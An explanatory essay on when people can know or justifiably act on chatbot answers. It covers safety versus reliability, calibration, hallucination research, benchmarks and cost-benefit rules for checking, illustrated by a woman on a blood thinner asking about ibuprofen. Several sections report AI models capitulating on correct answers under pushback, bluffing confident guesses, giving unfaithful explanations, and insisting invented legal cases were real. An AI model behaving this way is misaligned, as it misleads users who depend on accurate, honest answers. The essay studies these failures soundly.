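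The third premise rests mainly on hallucinations, which Pritchard says reveal what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference." Training has made true answers the default, but nothing in the system is concerned with truth, so it also easily produces false answers, including where we don't expect them. Pritchard adds that a system may describe an image correctly but get it badly wrong after a few pixels change, even though we can't see the difference. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers usually find such images by searching for changes that fool the system, and those changes may be very unlikely to occur in an ordinary photo.

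According to Pritchard, a person can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if she combines its answer with independent support. He recommends being alert to hallucinations and ready to check, not giving up chatbots. But being alert would do little by itself for the woman taking the blood thinner. A false claim about ibuprofen might not look odd to her, so she has to check it.

### How reliability and safety come apart

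The parachute is a poor example for separating the two properties, because a 1% failure rate is terrible for a parachute. Someone who made 100 jumps would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The probability and consequences of failure explain why we would refuse to jump, without any mention of safety. The reserve parachute doesn't separate the properties either, because it also makes the equipment more reliable. If each parachute fails independently once in 100 jumps, both fail once in 10,000.

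A lottery ticket's chance of winning may be one in tens of millions, and a newspaper probably misprints the winning numbers more often than that. If reliability were all that mattered to knowledge, a ticket holder would do better to rely on the odds than on the newspaper. Yet most people feel that only someone who has read the result in the newspaper knows that the ticket has lost.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this applies to a chatbot. A source's overall reliability R is an average over questions:

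R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where r₁ is the probability that it answers the first question correctly, w₁ is that question's share of everything people ask, and so on. Imagine two sources with R = 0.99. One always answers 99 out of 100 equally common questions correctly and always gets the last one wrong. The other has a 1% chance of error on every question. A user who asks the first source one of the 99 questions could not easily have got a false answer. With the second source, every true answer is a little like a losing lottery ticket. Pritchard's third premise treats generative systems as if they all resembled the second source, but he gives no evidence about how their errors are distributed.

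One argument for his premise is that the software usually draws each token at random. A few different draws could turn "avoid" into "take", just as a few different balls could turn a losing lottery ticket into a winner. But developers can set the software to pick the most probable token every time, which removes the randomness. And if one false draw in a billion were enough to make an answer unsafe, a newspaper report might be unsafe too, because a tired typesetter could introduce an error.

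A chatbot's answer about a well-documented drug also differs from the belief that a lottery ticket is a loser in that it depends on the facts. If the ticket had been a winner, its owner would still have believed it was a loser, since the odds would have looked the same. If ibuprofen had been harmless for people on blood thinners, pharmacologists would probably have written so, and a model trained on their writing would probably have answered differently. Robert Nozick made this kind of dependence a condition of knowledge, now called *sensitivity*: the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. There are reasons to prefer safety as a general condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists among its advantages that it also covers truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of arithmetic. But sensitivity still distinguishes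 the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen from an invented reference, which does not depend on the facts at all.

### Safe on some questions

The ibuprofen example raises a problem for the definition of safety. The drug's effect on clotting could not easily have been different, so the woman's belief that it is risky could not easily have been false, even if she formed it by tossing a coin. To rule out the coin toss, defenders of safety have to consider what else the same method could easily have led her to believe. For a chatbot, that includes the answers it would have given if she had asked again, worded the question differently or mentioned another detail.

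Vardi and Sedoc (2026) turn this idea into a graded scale in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. A recommendation has no warrant if nothing supports it in the situation the user asked about. It has *conditional* warrant if it is supported there but not in some reasonable narrower version of the situation, *basic* warrant if it holds in all the reasonable narrower versions, and *strong* warrant if it also holds in broader and related situations. For example, the advice to take paracetamol may hold for people on blood thinners in general but not for those who also have liver disease. The advice would then have conditional warrant, and the woman could learn from this rating which detail matters.

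To estimate these grades, Vardi and Sedoc repeat and vary the question and see whether the model's choice changes. On average, the grades were higher when experts had assigned higher grades in advance, and stronger grades went with more agreement among people who answered the same questions. Recommendations from the same model can therefore have very different support, so a blanket verdict on generative AI would be mistaken. But a stable choice can still be wrong, because a model that had absorbed a popular mistake could repeat it under every wording. Vardi and Sedoc also designed their test for choices that have no readily verifiable right answer.

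How safe the woman's belief is also depends on how we describe her method. If it is "believe whatever the chatbot says", the nearby cases include its answers about obscure court rulings, and her belief looks unsafe. If it is "believe this version about common painkillers", the answers in nearby cases may all be true. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, known as the *generality problem*. Every belief comes from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow, and they differ in reliability. A fair way to choose a description is to ask when she would trust the chatbot. If she would have believed an answer about any drug just as readily, the narrow description makes her belief look safer than it is. If she uses the chatbot only for common medicines, because a pharmacist told her that it does well on those, the narrow description fits.

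### What a retraction shows

Pritchard cites chatbots' readiness to withdraw false claims when challenged as evidence of their indifference. But they don't always withdraw them. ChatGPT, for example, assured the fined lawyer that the cases it had invented were real. The strength of Pritchard's evidence also depends on how often chatbots withdraw correct answers, which several teams of researchers have measured.

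*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback moved the two models from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. This fits Pritchard's description rather well, because a model that switched at random among four options would produce a gap of about this size. Every switch away from a correct answer would be a mistake, while only one in three switches away from a wrong answer would reach the correct one.

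*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) predicted that, in models of every size, pushback would destroy correct answers at a higher rate than it repaired wrong ones. In the smallest models, the rate of destruction was three to five times the rate of repair. But the two rates were about equal by seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a model), and in one model with 14 billion the repair rate was higher. The repair rates are noisy because there were far fewer wrong answers than right ones, but both families of models showed the same trend.

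Model size only partly explains why models change their answers when challenged. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 controlled exchanges with eleven leading models. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. A single rate of changed answers would count these as the same behaviour. The kind of challenge also matters. "I think you're wrong" contains hardly any evidence, so *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. A model that accepts such an argument has made a mistake, but honest people can make the same mistake without being indifferent to the truth.

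Even clear evidence that a model is indifferent would not settle whether its answers are safe, since a working thermometer is indifferent too. Pritchard needs evidence that the answers could easily have been false, and the model's reaction to a challenge is at best an indirect sign of that.

Another sign might be the explanation that comes with an answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes cases in which a model acts correctly but explains why incorrectly, and treats them as *epistemic luck*, success that does not come from competence. Some of these cases may be luck, but people also get things right by habit and explain them badly, as many native speakers do with grammar. If the chatbot warns the woman against ibuprofen and gives a false reason, she should check the warning, though it may still come from a dependable pattern in what pharmacologists have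 written.

### Would a pharmacist pass?

Pharmacists make mistakes too. If a 1% chance of error makes a chatbot unsafe, a pharmacist with the same error rate seems unsafe too, and patients would know much less than we suppose. Pritchard replies that experts' errors differ in kind, because even a confused expert is trying to be accurate. But he defines safety by how easily a belief could have been false, so trying to be accurate matters to safety only if it makes errors less likely in the case at hand.

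Pharmacists and chatbots often go wrong in different ways. A pharmacist who is unsure can look up the drug or ask a colleague, and her worst mistakes tend to have recognisable causes, such as exhaustion or two medicines with similar names. When none of these causes is present, a false answer may be a remote possibility. A chatbot can make a mistake with no cause that the user could notice, and present it in the same calm prose as a correct answer. This difference supports Pritchard's contrast better than indifference does, but it depends on the facts about each source. A hurried pharmacist answering from memory about a drug she rarely sees may be less safe than a well-tested system answering about a common one.

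### Answers with sources attached

If the woman opens a link in the chatbot's answer and reads in the official leaflet that she should not take ibuprofen with her medicine, her belief is based on the leaflet. The chatbot helped her find it, but she can know the leaflet's advice on ibuprofen even if the chatbot is unsafe. If she doesn't open the link, she is still trusting the chatbot, though perhaps a chatbot that gives links is a better one to trust.

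*Grounding Without Corrective Control* explains why a system that retrieves sources might be better than one that relies only on its training text. Retrieval lets new facts change the system's answers. If the drug regulator changed its advice last week, a system that fetches the current page can reflect the change, while a model working only from old text cannot. But an answer is under *corrective control* only if a live and sufficiently independent check detects errors and leads to their repair. A program that runs its own code and fixes it after a failed test has such a check. Fetching a page does not provide one, because it doesn't test whether the system's summary matches the page.

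Magesh and colleagues evaluated three legal research tools that retrieve sources and found that they gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these responses cited real cases for claims that the cases didn't support. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) points out that such errors are harder to catch than invented cases. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but to discover that a real case doesn't support a claim, she has to read it and work out what the court decided.

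Even for a careful reader, a link supplied by a chatbot is only a partly independent check on the chatbot's answer. The leaflet's publisher wrote it without the chatbot, so the reader can use it to correct the chatbot's summary. But the chatbot chose which page to show and may have passed over a newer warning. The reader avoids that problem if she goes to the regulator's website herself.

### Three conditions for warranted reliance

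Karnatak and colleagues offer a rival account of when reliance is justified. They ask what a system must provide for a particular user to have adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, check it, contest it or leave it alone. They have high-stakes professional work mainly in mind. They start from the idea that a trustworthy informant needs both competence and responsiveness to the people who depend on her, and they derive three conditions from it:

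- *Epistemic humility*: the system shows the limits of its competence, tells the user what to do about them, and keeps doing so when she asks for confirmation.
- *Epistemic access*: the user can in practice see which evidence supports a claim, find out why the system selected it, and challenge the answer.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. The term comes from Miranda Fricker, who used it for wrongs such as giving a speaker less credence out of prejudice.

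The account assumes accuracy and adds these conditions. Each has a threshold that depends on the setting, and doing well on one cannot make up for falling short on another. Karnatak and colleagues argue that all three are necessary by describing systems that meet only two and pointing out what is wrong with each system. This shows that the conditions are distinct, but not that each is necessary for warranted reliance, because a source can have a serious defect and still deserve to be believed on a given question.

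Humility comes closest to being necessary. A pharmacist who states everything with the same confidence is a worse informant than one who admits when she is unsure, but a patient can still learn from her about ibuprofen if she is always right about common painkillers. The patient needs some way to tell that ibuprofen falls within the pharmacist's competence, and a signal from the pharmacist is only one way. Such signals matter most for a chatbot that answers questions on everything, because users rarely have another guide to its limits. Accuracy tests don't measure humility well. Karnatak and colleagues cite the medical benchmark MetaMedQA, on which models that score well on standard questions do not reliably detect when none of the offered answers is correct.

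Access is harder to defend as a general requirement. Computational reliabilism was designed for processes that nobody can inspect, and most patients cannot assess the grounds of their doctor's advice. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that a patient can at least question her doctor, and that other doctors can examine his reasoning. That reply supports giving access to someone, perhaps a regulator or a hospital, but not to every user every time. Lawyers, however, have a professional duty to verify what they submit to a court, so a tool that makes verification impractical is unfit for their work even if it is usually right.

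The condition about injustice combines two concerns, whether unfairness makes an answer less reliable and whether the system treats other people unfairly. IatroBench put the same clinical problems to models as a patient's question and as a physician's. Across the five models compared, the physician's version brought more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. If the woman gets a poorer answer because she isn't a doctor, she has less reason to rely on it. Likewise, a recruiter has less reason to rely on a ranking of résumés if changing only a candidate's name can move them down. But a system could treat other people unfairly and still give this woman an accurate, well-supported warning about ibuprofen. That would be a good reason to criticise its makers, and perhaps to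 stop using it, but she could still know that ibuprofen is risky for her. The condition does help evaluators find errors that affect particular groups and that an average score would hide.

### Does action require knowledge?

Pritchard's first premise is broader than his conclusion about knowledge, because it makes safety a condition of appropriate reliance in general. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley have defended the related view that when a choice depends on whether something is true, we should treat it as a reason for action only if we know it. The way people ordinarily criticize each other's actions gives this view some support. If a man guesses that a pill is harmless and gives it to his wife, she can still complain that he didn't know, even if she comes to no harm.

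But people often make good decisions without knowing the relevant facts. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is 40% likely doesn't know that it will rain. The woman taking a blood thinner can sensibly skip ibuprofen tonight because of a warning that has only a fair chance of being right. The friend was wrong to tear up the lottery ticket because there was nothing to lose by keeping it, and this explanation doesn't require a rule about knowledge.

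Defenders of the rule reply that the person with the umbrella knows there is a good chance of rain and acts on that. Similarly, the woman may know there is a real chance that ibuprofen is dangerous for her, even if she doesn't know that it is. But to act on the chance that the chatbot is right, she would have to know roughly how often it is right about such questions, and she can't learn that just by taking its word. Many decision theorists would require only a reasonable estimate of the probability, whether or not it amounts to knowledge.

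Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that if a person knows something, her grounds are good enough for her to act on it. Whether she knows it can therefore depend on what is at stake. A healthy man who reads that ibuprofen is safe for him might know that it is, while the woman, on equally good evidence, might not know that it is safe for her, because she could bleed if it were not. Critics find it strange that a person could lose knowledge merely because an error would now do her more harm. Still, both sides can agree that the woman needs better grounds than the man does before she takes the pill.

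Her decision therefore depends on which answer she gets. If the chatbot's answer is to avoid ibuprofen, she can follow it without knowing that it is true, since the worst result is probably a bad night. If the answer is that ibuprofen is safe, then even if only one such answer in 100 is wrong, she would be accepting that risk when a pharmacist could check the answer in a few minutes.

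## How can a user judge whether a particular answer is right?

Suppose the woman with the blood thinner learns that her chatbot answers 90% of medical questions correctly. Before she reads its reply about ibuprofen, 90% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the reply will be correct. She then needs to know whether anything in the reply, or in the chatbot's answers when she asks again, should change that estimate.

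A signal helps only if it comes with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong)

If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, the odds are 9 to 1. Polished prose doesn't change those odds, because a language model's wrong answers are about as polished as its right ones. Suppose a user asks the question five times, and all five answers match in 95% of cases when the first one is right but in only 40% of cases when it is wrong. Five matching answers would raise the odds to about 21 to 1, a chance of just over 95%. A mismatch would lower the chance to about 43%. These figures are invented, but they show why a mismatch can lower confidence much more than a match raises it.

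### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers explain such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct sentence with a task that looks easier, sorting finished sentences into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

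share of output that is wrong ≳ 2 × share of sentences sorted wrongly

The sign ≳ means "roughly at least". The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The second is small when the model is well calibrated in a particular sense, which this stage of training encourages.

The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times. The argument holds even if the training text contains no mistakes,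 and real training text contains many.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing always pays. Of ten popular tests that they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score for answering is then

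p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

The human ratings used in training may also encourage models to make up answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than "I don't know."

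This explains why models still guess, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from test scores. Developers can reward abstention in their own training, whatever the public tests reward. Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Both claims can be true, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". The woman can still use a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer.

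### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, measures how well models recall facts in six fields, including health and law. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, with partial answers or none on the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on only about 5%. Leaving partial answers aside, Fable's answers were right about three times in four, and Carbon's more than nine times in ten. Someone who plans to act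 on an answer without checking it would do better with Carbon, even though Fable has the higher accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model that knows very little can still score well by declining to answer when it doesn't know. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test.

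Scores on the earlier version rose quickly. In November 2025, only three models had net scores above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. In 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5. The model answered 57% of questions correctly, so its net score implies that it answered about 37% incorrectly. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. Scores on the new version are not comparable with these because it leaves out questions that had become too easy to show differences between models.

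The questions on this test are specialised and hard, so an error rate of 22% doesn't mean that 22% of everyday answers are wrong. An AI system wrote the earlier version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, and a faulty question could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The test also measures recall, so we can learn little from it about how often a chatbot goes wrong when it looks things up.

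A narrower test gives quite different figures. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models invented names of software packages, which are ready-made components that programmers install. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names did not exist, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name but the lowest per response, 2.15%, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. No one can therefore say how often a model is wrong without specifying the task and what to count.

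### Finding similar questions

The woman needs the rate for questions like hers, and none of these is that rate. It is hard to tell which questions are like hers, because our sense of what is difficult doesn't reliably predict what a model can do. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Every answer was 2 or 3. A person can easily see that there is one, but the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right, so a weakness in one model may disappear in the next. A strength in one field also may not extend to another. In the first round of AA-Omniscience, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies.

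The analysis by Kalai and colleagues suggests a rough measure of similarity: how much people have written about the fact. Warnings about ibuprofen and the common blood thinners appear in countless leaflets and articles. An interaction described in a single case report is more like an obscure person's birthday, which few texts mention. A user can't see the training text, but she can consider which kind of fact she is looking for. Some mistakes are also widely repeated, though, so an answer about a widely covered fact can still be wrong.

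### Stated confidence

A chatbot may say it is "fairly sure" of an answer, or give a percentage if the user asks for one. To test how reliable these statements are, researchers group many answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct. We can judge weather forecasters the same way, since it should rain on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers.

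| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% | 10 points |

This system is overconfident, especially when its stated confidence is highest. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is (100 × 2 + 200 × 5 + 700 × 10) / 1,000 = 8.2 points. This is called the *expected calibration error*. A user with the table could correct for the overconfidence by reading "95%" as 85%.

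Perfectly calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for judging a single answer. If a system is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy, but users can't tell which answers to doubt. Confidence scores are useful when they are high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

The first stage of training tends to produce good calibration, at least in the probabilities that a model assigns. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after that stage and less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. This evidence counts against the claim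 in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that no internal confidence lies behind a model's "I'm not sure". But a model's internal probabilities are not the same as the confidence it states to the user. Vardi and Sedoc cite some studies in which stated confidence predicted correctness on factual questions, and others in which models were often overconfident, by an amount that depended on the model, the task and how they were asked.

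If training rewards guessing, it discourages a model from admitting doubt. When a model does admit doubt, that is probably a better reason to check the answer than a claim of certainty is to skip checking. Precision is also no reason to trust an answer more. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

### Asking again

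Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, as the three different birthdays did. Anyone who had seen only 15 June might have believed it. Researchers have used the same idea to flag doubtful claims automatically, and Vardi and Sedoc cite work in which choosing the most frequent of several answers improved accuracy. Magnus's view that asking one chatbot several times is little better than asking once therefore seems too harsh, at least when the answers differ.

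When repeated answers to a question agree, the user has a stronger case for trusting them, but they can still all be wrong. Ten runs of the letter-counting question gave ten wrong answers because every run had the same problem. A common error in the training text would have a similar effect. If the software always picks the most probable token, repeated answers will match whether or not they are true.

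The woman should ask each time in a new conversation, because within one conversation the model continues from its earlier reply. She should compare the advice rather than the wording, since two replies can be worded very differently and still contain the same advice to avoid ibuprofen. Asking "are you sure?" is a different test, because it hints that the answer was wrong.

### Explanations and sources

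If she asks why ibuprofen is unsafe, the chatbot may cite the drug's effects on platelets and the stomach lining. This explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the warning. The model produces both by continuing the text, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the computation behind the answer. For example, some models choose differently when someone merely reverses the order of two options. A model that picked an option because it came first could still produce a paragraph justifying the choice by cost and safety. Vardi and Sedoc cite work by Turpin et al. and Mayne et al. for the finding that models' explanations may not reflect what drove their answers.

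A user can still judge whether an unfaithful explanation is a good argument. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives an example in which the explanation exposed the mistake. The question was whether any publicly reported system would pass 90% on a coding test by June 2025. GPT-5.4, which could search the web, answered yes. In its explanation, the top scores so far were about 85%, and a result above 90% was "more likely than not" given the pace of improvement. A reader without expertise can see that 85% is below 90% and that the rest is a forecast. The explanation about platelets is harder to check this way, because the woman would need to know some pharmacology to find a flaw in it.

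The same example shows that search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The system found relevant evidence but concluded more than the evidence supported. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. A citation is most useful to a user who opens it and looks for the particular claim.

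### Persuasive answers

People sometimes judge an answer by whether it convinces them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how closely being convinced is related to being told the truth. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders tried to change participants' minds in typed conversations, mostly about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the humans did.

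The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims, true or false, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

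Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

These conversations differ from the woman's because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, and the participants discussed politics without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. An automated system did the fact-checking. Still, the results are good evidence that feeling convinced or well informed is a poor test of accuracy. They don't imply that persuasive answers are usually false, since some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A reply with many factual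 claims is also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the rest, 12 claims will all be right about 54% of the time, and 37 claims only about 15%.

### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc's *reliance certificate* combines repetition with several other tests to estimate the four grades of warrant for a choice between two options. Suppose a user asks whether someone who takes a blood thinner should use paracetamol or ibuprofen for back pain, and the model recommends paracetamol.

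| Test | Example | Grade if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask ten more times in the same words | No warrant |
| Reword it | Name ibuprofen first, or ask which drug is *worse* | No warrant |
| Narrow the context | Add that the person drinks heavily | Conditional warrant |
| Widen the context | Ask about adults with back pain in general | Basic warrant |

A choice that passes all four tests gets *strong* warrant. The tests form a strict sequence, so passing a later one can't make up for failing an earlier one. If swapping the order of the drugs changes the model's choice, the user has little reason to think that anything about the drugs supports it. If the choice changes in a narrower context, that points to a fact about herself that the woman needs to settle. If it changes in a wider context, the advice still holds for her, but she shouldn't pass it on to a brother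 who takes no blood thinner.

In the published version, a second AI model writes the variations, usually about four rewordings, eight narrower contexts and eight wider ones. These and the ten repetitions add about 30 queries for each recommendation. Few people would do this by hand for a question about a sore back, but software could. The rule is also strict, because the certificate records no warrant if even one of the ten repetitions gives the other choice. A model with a 5% chance of making the other choice on any one run has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

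### How well the certificate works

Vardi and Sedoc first tried the certificate on 40 questions with known expected grades, arranged in ten sets of four with one question for each grade. Subject experts wrote the questions or reviewed them before any model was tested on them. In all six models, the average grade stayed level or rose as the expected grade rose, and a statistical test supported the expected order in five. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model whose choices got "no warrant" on 36 of the 40 questions. Single grades were less dependable than the averages. Even with the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the certificate matched the expected grade exactly on only 60% of the questions.

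Vardi and Sedoc also used 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics. Between 20 and 22 people answered each question without seeing the models' recommendations. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the numbers of people on each side, divided by the total, so an even split scored 0 and unanimity scored 1. Stronger warrant was associated with more agreement in all seven models tested. The correlation was statistically significant in six of them, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59.

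The certificate also showed how stable a model's choice was, which stated confidence could miss. Asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence in their choices, but those choices changed when the question was repeated and reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 45% confidence when it had to choose whether Spanish or Russian was the more useful language, but its choice stayed the same in every test.

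Agreement in this study means that people agreed with one another, not that they agreed with the model or that either was right. People split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy. They split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, although two Claude models' choices on that question earned strong warrant. Both questions are largely factual, and the split among people isn't evidence that the facts are uncertain.

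The 40 graded questions are the closest thing to a test of correctness. Experts had named the better option in advance for 30 of them, and whenever a model's choice on one of these 30 earned more than the lowest grade, it matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but the questions were few and were written to illustrate the grades.

The certificate's main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model, which makes the same choice whatever the variation, would always earn strong warrant. The certificate may also grade a choice too highly, because any finite set of variations can miss one that would change the choice.

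## When is it better to accept an answer, check it or decide without it?

The woman taking a blood thinner can accept the chatbot's reply about ibuprofen, check it with a pharmacist, or decide without it. Decision theorists compare such options by their *expected loss*. They multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results.

### A rule for checking

The comparison needs six quantities:

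- *p*: the chance that the answer is right
- *L*: the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *c*: the cost of checking, in time as well as money
- *d*: the share of wrong answers that the check catches and repairs
- *q*: the chance that she would be right on her own
- *e*: the cost of the effort of deciding on her own

The expected losses are then:

accepting: (1 − p)L

checking: c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

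deciding alone: e + (1 − q)L

If she checks, she pays c for certain, and she suffers the loss L only when the answer is wrong and the check misses it. So checking beats accepting when

(1 − p)dL > c

Suppose the chatbot is right about such questions 95% of the time, a call to the pharmacist catches 80% of its errors, and the call takes $10 worth of the woman's time. The call saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × L, or 0.04L, on average, so it is worth making if L exceeds $250. These numbers and those in the table are only illustrative. The table adds two people who decide alone at a cost of $2 in effort: the woman, who has a 60% chance of being right, and a pharmacist who takes the same blood thinner and has a 99.5% chance.

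| Loss from an error | Accept | Check | Woman decides alone | Pharmacist decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $11 | $42 | $2.50 |
| $250 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $102 | $3.25 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $110 | $4,002 | $52 |

Deciding alone is better than accepting only if (q − p)L is greater than e, which requires q to be greater than p. The woman is less likely to be right than the chatbot, so deciding alone would take her more effort and lead to more mistakes. The pharmacist's best choice in all three rows is to decide alone.

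A wrong warning would cost the woman much less than a wrong reassurance, so the rule can give a different result for each. If she values a night of back pain at $40, checking a warning would save her $1.60 on average, so she should follow it without checking. If one dose in 100 led to a bleed that cost her $50,000, L for a reassurance would be $500, and she should call the pharmacist.

A more accurate chatbot makes checking less worthwhile. At p = 99%, the call is worth its cost only when L exceeds $1,250. People who check less as systems improve may therefore be acting sensibly, if they judge correctly how much the systems have improved on the questions they ask.

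### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the expected loss of the best choice without the information, minus the expected loss of the best choice with it. Information has no value for a decision if the person would do the same thing whatever she found out. For example, if the woman has only paracetamol at home and won't go out, learning more about ibuprofen can't change what she takes tonight. In the rule above, (1 − p)dL is the value of the information from the check, and c is the loss from doing the check.

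*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven AI models on 324 scenarios in which the researchers could calculate exactly whether a test was worth buying. The results don't show how people behave, but the scenarios illustrate how to compare a test's price with the losses it would prevent. In one, a team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The test would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models bought it. In 17 scenarios, neither available test could reduce later losses, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 15 of them. Some models also skipped tests that were worth the price. How often someone checks is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide.

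Information from one decision can also improve later ones. In another of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a team could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended or rely on one adviser. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but it revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser revealed whether that adviser was any good. Over three rounds, the expected cost was 8.681 when the team started with one adviser and 9.282 when it started with both.

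The woman can use the same reasoning if she doesn't know p. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be right 99% or 80% of the time. For a single question, she needs only the average, 89.5%, because the expected losses change linearly with p. But if she plans to ask many questions about her medicines, she may want to check the first few answers even when little is at stake. If she checks ten thoroughly and all are right, her estimate of p should rise to about 97%, and she should then call the pharmacist whenever L exceeds about $410. If one is wrong, her estimate should fall to about 85% and the threshold to about $80.

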